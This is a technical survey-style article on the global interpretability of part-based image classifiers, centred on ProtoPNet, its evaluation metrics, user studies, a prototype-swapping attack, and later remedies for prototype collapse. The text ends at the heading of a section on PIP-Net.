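# Global interpretability of part-based and compositional image networks

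## What it means to understand an image network globally

An image classifier takes a photograph, scores it against every entry in a fixed list of classes, such as bird species, and picks the class with the highest score. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic with millions of constants, called weights, learned from labelled photographs. Anyone with a copy of the network can read its weights, but they explain almost nothing by themselves. Interpretability research looks for descriptions of the computation that a person can follow.

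Part-based networks, one of the older proposals, detect learned parts, such as a beak or a wheel, and combine the detections into class scores by some rule. The parts and the rule stay fixed after training, so a person could in principle study them once and understand every decision the network makes, without a new explanation for each photograph. Inside the network, a "detected part" is a calculation on a list of numbers attached to a position in the image, and how far this approach works depends a good deal on that calculation.

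### From pixels to class scores

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels with three numbers each, for red, green and blue. A convolutional neural network (CNN) passes this grid through a stack of layers. In each layer a small filter, often 3 × 3 positions, slides across the grid. At each position the network multiplies the numbers under the filter by the filter's weights, adds them up, and typically replaces a negative total with zero. A layer has many filters, so it produces a long list of numbers for every position. Some layers move the filter two positions at a time, which halves the grid's width and height. ResNet-50, a widely used CNN from 2015, turns a 224 × 224 pixel photograph into a 7 × 7 grid with 2,048 numbers at each position. Each of those 49 lists is a patch feature, the vector that a network computes for one position in the image.

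The step from patch features to classes is short. For each of the numbers in the list, the network adds up (or averages) its values over the whole grid, then multiplies the total by a weight that belongs to the class. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, noticed something useful about this sum. With $a_{ik}$ for the $k$-th number at grid position $i$ and $v_{ck}$ for its weight in class $c$, the score of the class is

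$$\text{score}_c = \sum_k v_{ck}\Big(\sum_i a_{ik}\Big) = \sum_i \Big(\sum_k v_{ck}\,a_{ik}\Big).$$

The two sides differ only in the order of addition, but the right-hand side splits the score into one contribution per grid position. Zhou and colleagues drew those contributions as a heat map over the photograph, and the maps were good enough to locate objects. On a standard localisation test, their best network had a 37.1% error rate without training on boxes drawn around objects, compared with 34.2% for an older network that had trained on such boxes. Patch features evidently carry a lot of information about where things are.

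The other common design is the vision transformer, which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. It cuts an image of height $H$ and width $W$ into $N = HW/P^2$ square patches, each $P$ pixels on a side. A 224-pixel image with 16-pixel patches gives 196 of them. A learned linear map turns the pixels of each patch into a vector, which has 768 numbers in the smallest of their models, and the network adds another learned vector that encodes the patch's position. The sequence also includes one extra vector, the class token, which doesn't correspond to any patch. The smallest model then repeats two steps twelve times. First, self-attention adds to each vector a weighted mix of all the vectors in the sequence, with weights that depend on the vectors themselves. Then a small network transforms each vector separately. Finally, a linear layer computes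 the class scores from the class token.

In a transformer, then, information from any corner of the image can reach any patch feature in the first round. A CNN spreads information more slowly, a few positions per layer, but it has many layers. The receptive field of a patch feature is the region of the image that can affect it at all. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derived its width for a plain stack of layers, where layer $l$ has filters $k_l$ wide that move $s_l$ positions at a time:

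$$r_0 = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i.$$

If three layers have filters three positions wide, and the first layer's filters move two positions at a time, the receptive field is 1 + 2 + 4 + 4 = 11 pixels wide. ResNet-50's receptive field is 483 pixels wide, so even a corner position covers the whole of a 224-pixel photograph. The receptive field of Inception-ResNet-v2, from 2016, is 3,039 pixels wide.

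That is an upper limit, and pixels inside the field don't all count equally. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, pointed out that a central pixel can reach the output along many more paths than a pixel at the edge. In a stack of ten layers with filters two wide, along one dimension, the central pixel has 252 paths and the outermost pixel has one. Under simplifying assumptions, they proved that influence falls off from the centre in a bell curve whose width grows only with the square root of the number of layers. They also observed that the effective field grows during training. So a feature at the beak can carry information about the feet but doesn't have to, and how much it carries must be measured. Measurements on recent vision transformers are discouraging. Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymy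 in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, found that the features of each part encode information from the whole object.

### Local and global explanation

A local explanation describes why the network gave its answer on one image, while a global explanation is a single account of the network's behavior, meant to hold for all images. A toy classifier with three part detectors and two classes shows the difference. Each detector returns an activation between 0 (no sign of the part) and 1 (a perfect match). The classifier is given two photographs of woodpeckers, A and B, and the bird in B has hardly any red on its head.

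| Part detector | Weight for woodpecker | Weight for duck | Activation in A | Activation in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red crown | 3 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Chisel-shaped bill | 2 | −1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Webbed foot | −2 | 4 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

For photograph A, the woodpecker score is 3 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.8 − 2 × 0.0 = 4.3 and the duck score is 0.9 − 0.8 + 0.0 = 0.1. For photograph B, the scores are 0.3 + 1.8 − 0.2 = 1.9 and 0.1 − 0.9 + 0.4 = −0.4. The answer is "woodpecker" both times, but the local explanations differ. The crown supplies most of the woodpecker score in A (2.7 of 4.3), while the bill supplies nearly all of it in B. Someone who had read only the explanation of A might reasonably but wrongly conclude that this classifier needs a red crown.

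The global explanation consists of the three detectors and the six weights, which stay the same while the activations change from photograph to photograph. It also covers photographs not yet taken. A red-headed duck with its feet in view would activate the crown and foot detectors fully and the bill detector hardly at all, which gives 3 − 2 = 1 for woodpecker and 1 + 4 = 5 for duck. Wolf, Kavak and colleagues (2025), in *SIC*, make the same distinction between global and local explanations using logistic regression, a standard statistical model that also adds weighted inputs. In that model, the coefficients are the global explanation, and multiplying them by the values of one case gives the local one.

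### Which kind is harder to compute

Since a global explanation has to cover every image, one might expect it to be the harder of the two to produce. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, proved that this depends on the kind of model. They worked with several precisely defined sorts of explanation, of which the most useful here is the sufficient reason: a set $S$ of input features that settles the answer whatever values the other features take. Write $(\mathbf{x}_S; \mathbf{z}_{\bar S})$ for an input that has its features in $S$ from $\mathbf{x}$ and the rest from $\mathbf{z}$. Then $S$ is a local sufficient reason for the model $f$ at $\mathbf{x}$ if

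$$f(\mathbf{x}_S; \mathbf{z}_{\bar S}) = f(\mathbf{x}) \quad \text{for every } \mathbf{z},$$

and a global one if this holds for every $\mathbf{x}$ as well.

Suppose the toy detectors can return only 1 or 0. Subtracting the duck score from the woodpecker score gives 2 × crown + 3 × bill − 6 × foot, and the answer is "woodpecker" if this is above zero. In any photograph with a webbed foot, the foot alone is a sufficient reason for "duck", because crown and bill together add at most 5. A global explanation still needs all three parts, because each one changes the answer for some combination of the other two.

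Finding the smallest local set is easy in a linear model like this one. It only requires sorting the parts by how far each could swing the total against the answer, then fixing them from the largest swing down until the rest can no longer flip the answer. Deciding whether a part ever matters is harder. The crown matters only if some combination of the other weights brings the total to within two points of the threshold, and the number of combinations doubles with every part added. Bassan and colleagues proved that, for linear models, finding the smallest local sufficient reason takes polynomial time (the work grows as a power of the number of features). They also proved that the global version is coNP-complete, so no polynomial-time method exists for it unless P = NP.

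For decision trees, the order is reversed, and the global task takes polynomial time while the local one is NP-complete. The global task is also easier for neural networks with hidden layers, although both tasks are hard. This is because any non-trivial model has exactly one minimal global sufficient reason, so an algorithm can remove features in any order and always end with the same set. But a single input can have exponentially many minimal local sufficient reasons, and the algorithm has to find the smallest.

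The unique global set is easy to compute but can be useless to a reader, because it contains every feature that ever matters, which for photographs may be nearly every pixel. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, therefore relaxed the definition so that the set has to preserve the answer only with a chosen average probability. When that probability is measured over a fixed dataset, minimal global reasons can be computed in polynomial time even for neural networks, while computing minimal local ones remains NP-hard. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025), in *Additive Models Explained*, studied models that add up one term per input feature. With continuous inputs and a small neural network behind each term, even checking a proposed local sufficient reason is coNP-hard. Many part-based classifiers similarly compute a readable sum, but the difficulty lies in its terms,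 which come from a deep network.

### Four questions

None of these theorems measures whether a person ends up understanding anything. For a part-based network, that turns on the components, meaning the fixed learned units that the explanation treats as building blocks, and on the combining rule, the fixed computation that turns their activations into a class decision. Four questions have to be put to them:

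1. Does a component mean the same thing in every image?
2. Does its evidence come from the region that the explanation credits?
3. Is the combining rule short enough to read?
4. Can someone who knows the components and the rule predict the network's output?

Researchers test whether a component keeps the same meaning across images by using photographs on which people have marked the object parts. Consistency is how reliably the component falls on the same marked part across images, and stability is how reliably it stays there when the image is changed slightly. Some components do not keep one meaning. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) reports that users of PIP-Net, a network that scores images by learned parts, often find parts with no clear concept behind them, and it includes examples of parts whose best-matching patches show different things. A unit that responds to several unrelated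 things is called polysemantic. One suspected cause is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units by spreading each feature over several units.

Information spreads between patches as it passes through a network, which makes it harder to tell which regions of an image supply the evidence for a class. If a patch feature at the crown also encodes the colour of the wings, a heat map can highlight only the crown even though part of the evidence comes from the wings. Leakage is evidence that an explanation credits to one part but that comes from other parts of the image. Some designs rule it out by construction. In IsoPartFormer, the network that *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) describes, every term of a class score depends only on the patches credited with it.

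The rule's size matters more than its form. A single linear layer from 2,000 components to 200 classes is about as simple in form as a rule can be, but it has 400,000 weights, too many for anyone to read.

A good answer to one of these questions doesn't guarantee a good answer to the others. The crown detector could locate the crown in every photograph even if its activation depends on the wings. A detector restricted to pixels of the head couldn't be influenced by the wings, but it might respond to a red crown in one photograph and a red eye-ring in the next. A rule with three weights is short even if its three components are meaningless. And a person who knew the parts and weights perfectly could still fail to predict the output, because they would also have to estimate the activations by eye, and a close decision may depend on whether a match counts as 0.6 or 0.8.

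People can also predict a network's output without understanding the network. Networks are usually right, so anyone who knows birds can predict "duck" for a photograph of a duck. Correct predictions are evidence of understanding mainly when the network gets the image wrong, or when people who have seen the explanation predict better than people who haven't.

### Faithfulness, fidelity and simulatability

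Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what the network actually computes. Wolf and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which an explanation is faithful only if it satisfies six formal axioms. One of these, completeness, requires the contributions of the input features to add up to the difference between the network's output and its output on a neutral baseline input. They judge that ProtoPNet, which compares image patches with learned prototypes, offers both local and global explanations, but that neither kind is faithful by this definition.

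Fidelity is the share of images on which a network and a simpler stand-in model that imitates it give the same decision. A stand-in that agrees with the network on 930 of 1,000 photographs has a fidelity of 93%. *Alike Parts* (Karolczak and Stefanowski, 2026) uses the term this way for a surrogate model built from prototypes. Fidelity does not measure whether either model is correct, and it does not establish faithfulness. If every duck in the test photographs is on water, a stand-in that responds to water will agree perfectly with a network that responds to webbed feet, even though the two would disagree about a duck walking across a lawn.

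Simulatability is how well a person who has been given an explanation can predict the network's output. *Greybox XAI* (2022), by Bennetot, Franchi and colleagues, ranks it as the highest of three degrees of transparency. The lowest, algorithmic transparency, requires only that a user can follow the process from input to output. Decomposability requires every input, parameter and calculation to make sense without further tools. A simulatable model must also be small enough for a person to think through as a whole. Bennetot and colleagues treat simulatability as a property of the model, but researchers can also test it by giving people the explanation and counting their correct predictions.

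### Parts built in and parts recovered afterwards

Fidelity matters only for some part-based explanations. If designers build a network from parts, its class scores are the output of the rule that combines them, so the scores and the rule automatically agree. The parts still may not mean what the pictures of them suggest. Post-hoc methods recover parts from a finished network that wasn't designed this way, so the resulting description can be wrong, or right about only some of the images.

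The best-known post-hoc methods, LIME and SHAP, explain individual predictions, and Bennetot and colleagues object that this leaves the user without a view of the model as a whole. One way to provide that view is to collect many local explanations and condense them. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) does this by matching each photograph with a similar one whose parts people have labelled, transferring the labels, and searching for the sets of parts that account for the network's prediction. It then searches for a short list of these sets that covers the predictions on the entire dataset.

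Recognition by parts is older than deep learning. Its best-known form is the deformable part model, which Felzenszwalb, Girshick and colleagues, in *Object Detection with Discriminatively Trained Part Based Models*, set out in 2010. *Visual Object Detection with Deformable Part Models* (2013), an overview by the same team, describes the idea as local part templates plus geometric constraints on where the parts may lie. Each part has an expected place $p$ relative to the object, and the model searches nearby for the displacement $\delta$ with the best balance of match and distance:

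$$\text{part score} = \max_{\delta}\,\big[\,\text{match}(p+\delta) - \text{penalty}(\delta)\,\big].$$

Suppose a wheel template matches with a score of 5 at its expected position and 8 two steps to the left. If the penalty for two steps is 2, the model places the wheel on the left, with a score of 6. In *End-to-End Integration of a Convolutional Network, Deformable Parts Model and Non-Maximum Suppression* (2014), the penalty depends on the horizontal and vertical offsets and their squares. The object's total score is the sum of the part scores and a score for its overall shape. Training required no part labels because the learning procedure treated the parts' positions as unknowns to be filled in.

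The question about regions was easy to answer for these models, almost by accident, because their templates matched histograms of edge directions. Each histogram describes only a small neighbourhood of the image, so evidence for a wheel came from roughly where the wheel was. Girshick, Iandola and colleagues (2014) then showed in *Deformable Part Models are Convolutional Neural Networks* that each step of the procedure is equivalent to a layer of a CNN. They also replaced the edge histograms with learned features, which improved detection significantly. But learned features have wide receptive fields, so parts were no longer tightly linked to their own pixels.

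Most work on part-based classifiers since then has used one set of bird photographs, CUB-200-2011 (CUB). Caltech, which hosts it, lists 11,788 images in 200 categories, or about 59 per category. Each image has 15 part locations, 312 yes-or-no attributes and a box around the bird. Wah, Branson and colleagues, in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, had several workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, filter the images and annotations. The part locations make CUB convenient because a researcher can check whether a supposed beak component lands on the beak in thousands of photographs without asking people to judge. Some CUB images also appear in ImageNet, the collection on which many networks are first trained, and Caltech warns that a network may therefore have trained on photographs from the CUB test set. This may somewhat inflate accuracy figures on CUB.

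## How ProtoPNet classifies by resemblance to learned parts

Most later part-based classifiers build on ProtoPNet or challenge its approach. In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) modelled it on how a birdwatcher might defend an identification, for example by saying that a bird is a clay-coloured sparrow because its head looks like the head of a known clay-coloured sparrow. The network compares patches of the photograph with a fixed set of learned vectors, called prototypes, each of which comes with a picture cropped from a training image. These pictures and the weights that link them to species would be the global explanation, and its quality would depend mostly on the pictures.

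### From patch features to a class score

The first stage is an ordinary CNN without its classification layer. Chen and colleagues tried six such networks on CUB photographs cropped to the bird. They added two small layers that output a 7 × 7 grid of patch features, each a vector of 128, 256 or 512 numbers. A prototype is a vector of the same length, and each of the 200 species has ten prototypes of its own.

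The network measures the squared distance between a prototype $p$ and a patch feature $z$ and converts it into a similarity:

$$s(z,p)=\log\frac{\lVert z-p\rVert^2+1}{\lVert z-p\rVert^2+\epsilon}.$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ keeps the similarity finite when the two vectors are identical. If $\epsilon$ is 0.0001, an exact match scores 9.2, a squared distance of 0.01 scores 4.6, and a squared distance of 1 scores 0.7, so one close match scores more than six distant ones combined.

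Each prototype gets 49 similarities, one per grid position, which can be enlarged into a heat map over the photograph. Only the largest of the 49 enters the class score, a step known as max pooling. This throws away the position of the match. A deformable part model would subtract a penalty for a head in the wrong place, but ProtoPNet gives a head prototype the same score wherever its best match turns up. The final layer then adds up the results with one weight $w_{cj}$ for each pair of class $c$ and prototype $j$:

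$$\text{score}_c=\sum_j w_{cj}\,\max_{z}\,s(z,p_j).$$

At the start of training, the weight is 1 if the prototype belongs to the class and −0.5 if it doesn't. Here is the whole calculation for a miniature ProtoPNet with two species and two prototypes each, using invented distances and $\epsilon$ = 0.0001:

| Prototype | Smallest squared distance | Similarity | Weight for clay-coloured | Weight for Brewer's |
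|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clay-coloured sparrow, head | 0.01 | 4.6 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Clay-coloured sparrow, wing | 0.1 | 2.4 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Brewer's sparrow, head | 0.5 | 1.1 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Brewer's sparrow, wing | 0.2 | 1.8 | −0.5 | 1 |

The clay-coloured sparrow scores 4.6 + 2.4 − 0.5 × 1.1 − 0.5 × 1.8 = 5.55, and Brewer's sparrow scores 1.1 + 1.8 − 0.5 × 4.6 − 0.5 × 2.4 = −0.6. The similarities used here are about the same size as real ones. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker scores 6.499 against a head prototype of its own species and 4.392 against a wing prototype.

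### How training ties prototypes to photographs

Training has three stages. In the first, the CNN and the prototypes change together while the final weights stay fixed. The quantity to minimise combines the usual penalty for wrong classifications with two further costs. For $n$ training photographs, where photograph $i$ shows species $y_i$ and $P_{y_i}$ is that species' set of prototypes, they are

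$$\text{cluster}=\frac1n\sum_i\,\min_{p\in P_{y_i}}\,\min_{z}\,\lVert z-p\rVert^2,\qquad \text{separation}=-\frac1n\sum_i\,\min_{p\notin P_{y_i}}\,\min_{z}\,\lVert z-p\rVert^2.$$

The cluster cost is low when each photograph contains a patch close to at least one prototype of its species, and the separation cost is low when all its patches are far from the prototypes of other species. Because the cluster cost depends only on the closest prototype, all ten of a species' prototypes can represent the same part, such as a wing, without penalty, and in practice many of them do.

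After this stage the prototypes are vectors that don't correspond to any image. The second stage, projection, replaces each one with the nearest patch feature from any training photograph of the same species. Each prototype is then identical to the feature at a known position in a known photograph, which justifies representing it with a picture. To make the picture, Chen and colleagues enlarge the prototype's heat map to the size of that photograph and crop the smallest rectangle that contains the top 5% of values.

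Moving the prototypes could change the network's answers. Chen and colleagues proved that it doesn't for some images, provided that the prototypes move only a little (a constant $\delta$ between 0 and 1 sets the limit) and have no weight for other classes. With $m$ prototypes per class, the correct class's score can then fall by at most $\Delta = m\log((1+\delta)(2-\delta))$, and no other score can rise by more than $\Delta$. A correct answer therefore stays the same if its class leads by at least $2\Delta$. For ten prototypes per class, however, $\Delta$ is always above 10 log 2, or about 6.9, so the guarantee only covers images with a lead of at least roughly 14 points.

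The third stage changes only the weights of the final layer. A penalty pushes the weights between prototypes and classes other than their own from −0.5 towards zero, because Chen and colleagues wanted the network to rely less on reasoning of the form "this is species A because it lacks the marks of species B".

ProtoPNet loses little accuracy compared with the same CNN without prototypes. On the cropped photographs, its accuracy was at most 3.5 percentage points lower (78.0% against 81.5% for ResNet-152), and it was higher with two of the six CNNs.

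### The length of the global explanation

For CUB, the full explanation consists of 2,000 prototypes (10 for each of 200 classes) and 400,000 weights. Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, retrained ProtoPNet and found that 99.3% of the weights were practically zero, which leaves about 2,800. A person would therefore have to learn about 4,800 prototypes and weights. At one minute per prototype, the prototypes alone would take 33 hours.

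The rule for any one species is much shorter, with ten pictures and an average of 14 weights, a few of them negative. Someone interested only in woodpeckers could learn the rules for those species. But the network chooses a species only if it outscores the 199 others, and in the retrained network an average photograph activated 1,348 of the 2,000 prototypes to more than a tenth of the strongest similarity. Chen and colleagues also raised accuracy to 84.8% by adding up the scores of three ProtoPNets. They correctly describe the result as having the same interpretable form with more prototypes, but a reader would have three times as much to study.

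In practice, people see only the ten or so strongest prototypes for a given photograph, which is a local explanation. Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, tested whether these are enough by deleting the rest and rerunning the network. Most of ProtoPNet's decisions stayed the same with ten prototypes.

### Similar to the network, similar to a person

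The pictures are a good guide only if patches that are close together in feature space also look alike. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) tested this and its converse on three ProtoPNets trained on CUB.

One experiment started with photographs that ProtoPNet classified correctly and prototypes that it matched in a sensible place. For each, the researchers computed a faint noise pattern to move the match elsewhere, changing no pixel value by more than 8 on a scale of 255. In one case, the noise moved a head prototype's match from the bird's head to its stomach, with an even higher similarity. The two photographs look the same to a person, and the network classified both correctly, so only the explanation changed.

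Noise like this doesn't occur by accident, and neural networks were already known to be vulnerable to it. The other experiment is more worrying because it needs no attacker. Hoffmann and colleagues picked 100 of the 200 species at random, saved their training images as low-quality JPEG files and trained new networks on the mixture. When they tested the networks on compressed and uncompressed versions of the same photographs, the uncompressed versions had much lower similarity to the strongest prototype and were classified less accurately. The networks had evidently learned to associate compression traces with certain species. But the prototype's picture still shows a piece of a bird, and nobody could guess from it that compression matters. Hospitals that pool scans from different machines could easily create the same problem. Training on perturbed images made the networks more robust but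 somewhat less accurate.

These experiments rest largely on selected examples, so they don't establish how often a match looks wrong on ordinary photographs. User studies come closer to measuring this. In *HIVE* (2021), Sunnie Kim and colleagues showed nearly 1,000 participants explanations from four methods, including ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, which arranges prototypes in a decision tree. The explanations led people to trust predictions even when the predictions were wrong, and people could not use the explanations to tell right predictions from wrong ones. Participants also rated how similar prototypes and matched patches looked. Davoodi and colleagues criticise the study's fine-grained rating scales, on the grounds that people disagree about what each step means, and its rectangular crops, which often include more than the matched region.

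Their own study avoids both. They outlined the matched region exactly and asked workers on Mechanical Turk simpler questions about six prototype networks, trained on birds, on cars and on a small set of cats, dogs and their relatives. One test asked whether the outlined region of a prototype was a good reason for naming the object. Another asked whether a prototype and the patch it matched showed the same thing. In the last, participants saw the ten strongest prototypes for a photograph and had to guess the network's decision. Four of the networks did as follows:

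| Network | Prototype acceptable | Match looks similar | Decision guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| TesNet (keeps a class's prototypes at right angles) | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | not tested |
| ProtoPool (shares prototypes between classes) | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |

The middle column is the most damaging because the design depends on the claim that "this looks like that." People agreed with that claim in about two cases out of five, and no network did better than 43%.

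The 96% in the last column is limited evidence of simulatability, because participants could answer without looking at the pictures. Each prototype came with a confidence value and its class number, so they could add up the values for each class. Davoodi and colleagues also made the task easier by excluding every photograph for which ten prototypes were not enough to reproduce the decision. The result shows that people can follow ProtoPNet's combining rule once they have the activations. For a new photograph they would have to estimate the activations by eye, and the 40% suggests that they would do it badly.

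Davoodi and colleagues offer a plausible reason for the mismatch. Training rewards a network for telling classes apart, which only requires a patch to be closer to the right prototype than to the wrong ones, even if a person wouldn't see the two as similar. On the cat and dog images, TesNet reached about 88% accuracy with one prototype for each of the seven classes, and those prototypes bore very little resemblance to the patches they matched.

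### Scoring prototypes against marked parts

User studies are expensive and hard to repeat. Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, replaced the human judges with CUB's part locations. For prototype $j$ and photograph $x$, they draw a box of fixed size around the point of highest similarity and note which marked parts fall inside. Write $o^j_i(x)=1$ if part $i$ is in the box and 0 if it isn't, and let $a^j_i$ be the average of $o^j_i(x)$ over the test photographs of the prototype's own species. With $M$ prototypes in total, the consistency score is

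$$S_{\text{con}}=\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathbb 1\big\{\max_i a^j_i\ge\mu\big\},$$

the share of prototypes that have some part in the box at least a fraction $\mu$ of the time. Suppose that $\mu$ is 0.8 and a species has 30 test photographs. A prototype with the beak in its box in 27 of them counts as consistent (27/30 = 0.9). One that lands on the beak in 15 and on the wing in the other 15 doesn't.

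The stability score compares each photograph with a copy that has a little noise $\xi$ added. It is the share of cases in which the list of parts in the box stays exactly the same, averaged over prototypes:

$$S_{\text{sta}}=\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\ \underset{x}{\text{average}}\ \mathbb 1\big\{o^j(x)=o^j(x+\xi)\big\}.$$

Both scores check where a prototype matches an image, but not what it responds to there. The stability score also counts a prototype that always matches the background as perfectly stable, because its list is empty both before and after the noise is added.

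That gap probably explains the strange results Zhu, Fan and colleagues report in *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* (2025). They trained ProtoPNet on top of DINOv2, a vision transformer that learned its features without labels. With three prototypes per species, accuracy was 88.5% and stability 68.4%, but consistency was only 0.8%, or about five prototypes out of 600. In the two examples they picture, the strongest matches lie mostly outside the bird. The result also fits poorly with Huang and colleagues' finding that consistency and stability rise together with accuracy.

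Huang and colleagues trace the failures to two causes. First, features in deep layers no longer line up well with positions in the photograph, so a match at one grid cell may not reflect the pixels at that position. Second, the training objective is contradictory, because a prototype of the chipping sparrow's wing has to match that bird's wing but not the nearly identical wing of the field sparrow. They also noticed that the last stage of training gives some prototypes a negative weight for their own class, so resembling one of these prototypes lowers a bird's score for its own species. Their improved network aligns deep features with those of an early layer, which still preserve position, and lets each prototype add only to the score of its own class.

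### Car parts as bird prototypes

Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, attacked the projection step. They used ProtoViT, a descendant of ProtoPNet that runs on vision transformers and has a similar projection step, and trained it to recognise the CUB species in the normal way. Then they searched a collection of car photographs for the patches whose features came closest to the stored prototypes. They replaced the prototypes with those patches and trained the network a little further, which produced a classifier that recognised birds by comparing them with parts of cars.

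With prototypes drawn from car photographs, the network classified birds almost as well as before. Accuracy fell from 87.2% to 85.7% for the best of three transformers and from 86.1% to 83.6% for the next, but the smallest lost more, falling from 84.5% to 77.8%. Simply running the ordinary projection step on car photographs gave much lower accuracy (69% to 77%), which may be why nobody had noticed the problem earlier. In one of the resulting explanations, the strongest evidence for a least auklet, a small seabird, was that its eye resembled a headlight, with a similarity of 3.23 out of a possible 4.

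The classification depends on the stored vectors, and the pictures come from whatever photographs the developer uses for projection. If a car patch has nearly the same feature vector as a bird patch, swapping them hardly affects the scores. Chen and colleagues' theorem limits how far a prototype may move but doesn't restrict what the new patch shows. High accuracy after projection is therefore no evidence that the pictures are right.

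The attack requires full control over the network, and an honest developer would project the prototypes onto bird images. Baniecki and Biecek also tested only ProtoViT, so it is unknown how much accuracy the original ProtoPNet would lose. Still, the experiment casts doubt on how people interpret prototypes even in models that nobody has tampered with. The vector behind the auklet's eye evidently encodes something that a headlight shares, perhaps a bright round spot on a darker surface. Someone who sees a picture of an eye will conclude that the component detects eyes, and can't tell from one picture that it is broader than that. Baniecki and Biecek call this visual confirmation bias, in which people see a plausible likeness and assume that the network uses it. They point out that their own readings of the car prototypes, such as "black wing matches black car door", are also guesses.

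### Fewer prototypes and better-spread ones

Researchers have made many attempts to repair the design since 2018. Schlinge and colleagues compared ProtoPNet with two of its successors, ProtoPool and PIP-Net, under identical conditions. ProtoPool cut the number of prototypes on CUB from 2,000 to 205. PIP-Net, which has no separate prototype vectors and allows only positive weights, ended up with 858, and an average photograph activated 68 of them. PIP-Net was also the most accurate, at 74.0%, compared with 70.2% for ProtoPNet and 67.3% for ProtoPool. These accuracies are 5 to 10 points below those in the original reports, mainly because the training settings differed. All three networks had low consistency on a modified version of Huang and colleagues' score, though PIP-Net was slightly ahead.

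A network with few prototypes can still make decisions that are hard to follow, because the evidence may be spread thinly over many shared prototypes. When Davoodi and colleagues kept only ProtoPool's ten strongest prototypes, 12% of its decisions stayed the same, and keeping 100 of its 202 prototypes raised this to only 39%. Deleting bad prototypes has not worked well either. Chen and colleagues proposed pruning prototypes that match mixed classes, which they took to be mostly background. In the retrained ProtoPNet, this removed only about 108 of 2,000 prototypes and lowered accuracy by a point, so the network had been using them.

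Recent work has focused on prototype collapse, in which several of a class's prototypes converge on the same region. *Diverse by Design* (Lin and Wright, 2026) shows a ProtoPNet in which six of a species' ten prototypes lie on almost the same wing pattern. The ten prototypes for such a species show perhaps five distinct features, and the explanation omits anything the network has learned about the beak or legs.

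Zhu and colleagues prevent collapse by not training the prototypes at all. They take the patch features of all birds of one species, discard the background and sort the rest into groups of equal size, one group per prototype. Each prototype is the average of its group. Because the groups must be equal, the wing can't claim all of them. The prototypes then stay fixed while a small added part of the network adapts to them. To measure the effect, Zhu and colleagues introduced a distinctiveness score, which is one minus the average overlap between the boxes around a class's prototypes. With DINOv2 and five prototypes per species, they report:

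| Network | Consistency | Stability | Distinctiveness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 1.3% | 63.8% | 12.0% | 88.2% |
| ProtoPool | 29.3% | 57.5% | 89.6% | 89.9% |
| TesNet | 58.6% | 74.6% | 81.9% | 90.4% |
| Huang and colleagues | 67.8% | 74.4% | 72.1% | 90.1% |
| Zhu and colleagues | 66.4% | 83.0% | 94.5% | 90.8% |

Accuracy varies by less than three points while consistency ranges from 1% to 68%, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would miss the difference. Much of the result is due to DINOv2, since the group averages already reached 63.7% consistency and 78.0% accuracy without adapting the network. One drawback is that an average isn't a real patch, so the picture is again only the nearest available example.

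Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *This Looks Distinctly Like That*, explain prototype collapse through neural collapse, a known tendency for the features of each class to shrink towards a single average late in a classifier's training. If all patch features of a species were the same vector, the best position for all its prototypes would be that vector too. The network would then be unable to tell a wing from a beak, so this account is better understood as describing a tendency during training than the state of finished networks. Their remedy forces the prototypes of a class to have length one and be at right angles to each other, so they cannot coincide. Earlier networks, such as TesNet, only penalised excessive similarity between prototypes. Vectors at right angles can still respond to the same region, so Jia and colleagues add penalties for diffuse and overlapping heat maps. Training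 can also switch off prototypes that a class doesn't need, and the network ends up using three for most CUB photographs.

On CUB, consistency rose from 56.0% for ProtoPNet to 76.8%, and accuracy with ResNet-50 rose from 84.0% to 88.4%. Without the right angles, consistency fell back to 65.0%. Stability improved less, from 42.0% to 49.2%, so even in this network slight noise changes the parts in the box about half the time. Zhu and colleagues, using a different backbone and settings, measured a consistency of 1.3% for ProtoPNet rather than 56.0%, so the scores are comparable within a study but hardly between studies.

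Lin and Wright give each of a class's ten prototypes its own attention head, a separate learned way of mixing information from different positions. They also penalise matches on the background, using masks that separate the bird from its surroundings. Accuracy rose from 76.1% to 81.7%. A coverage score, which combines how many prototypes land on a marked part with how many parts have a prototype, rose from 0.443 to 0.596. The strictest limits on background made the network worse, so a little context seems to help. The method may increase leakage, because attention blends distant parts of the image before the network compares them with the prototypes.

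Good scores may not require built-in prototypes. *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* (2024) reports extracting prototypes from ordinarily trained CNNs and scoring 4 to 9 points higher on consistency than earlier prototype networks on four architectures.

Most of these gains concern the location and spread of prototypes. Jia and colleagues did ask 50 people to compare their network with ProtoPNet and TesNet, and it did better than both on how distinct the regions were, whether the evidence was sufficient and how concise the explanation was. They didn't ask whether the matched patches looked alike, the criterion on which people had found ProtoPNet weakest.

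## How PIP-Net puts prototypes on a scoring sheet

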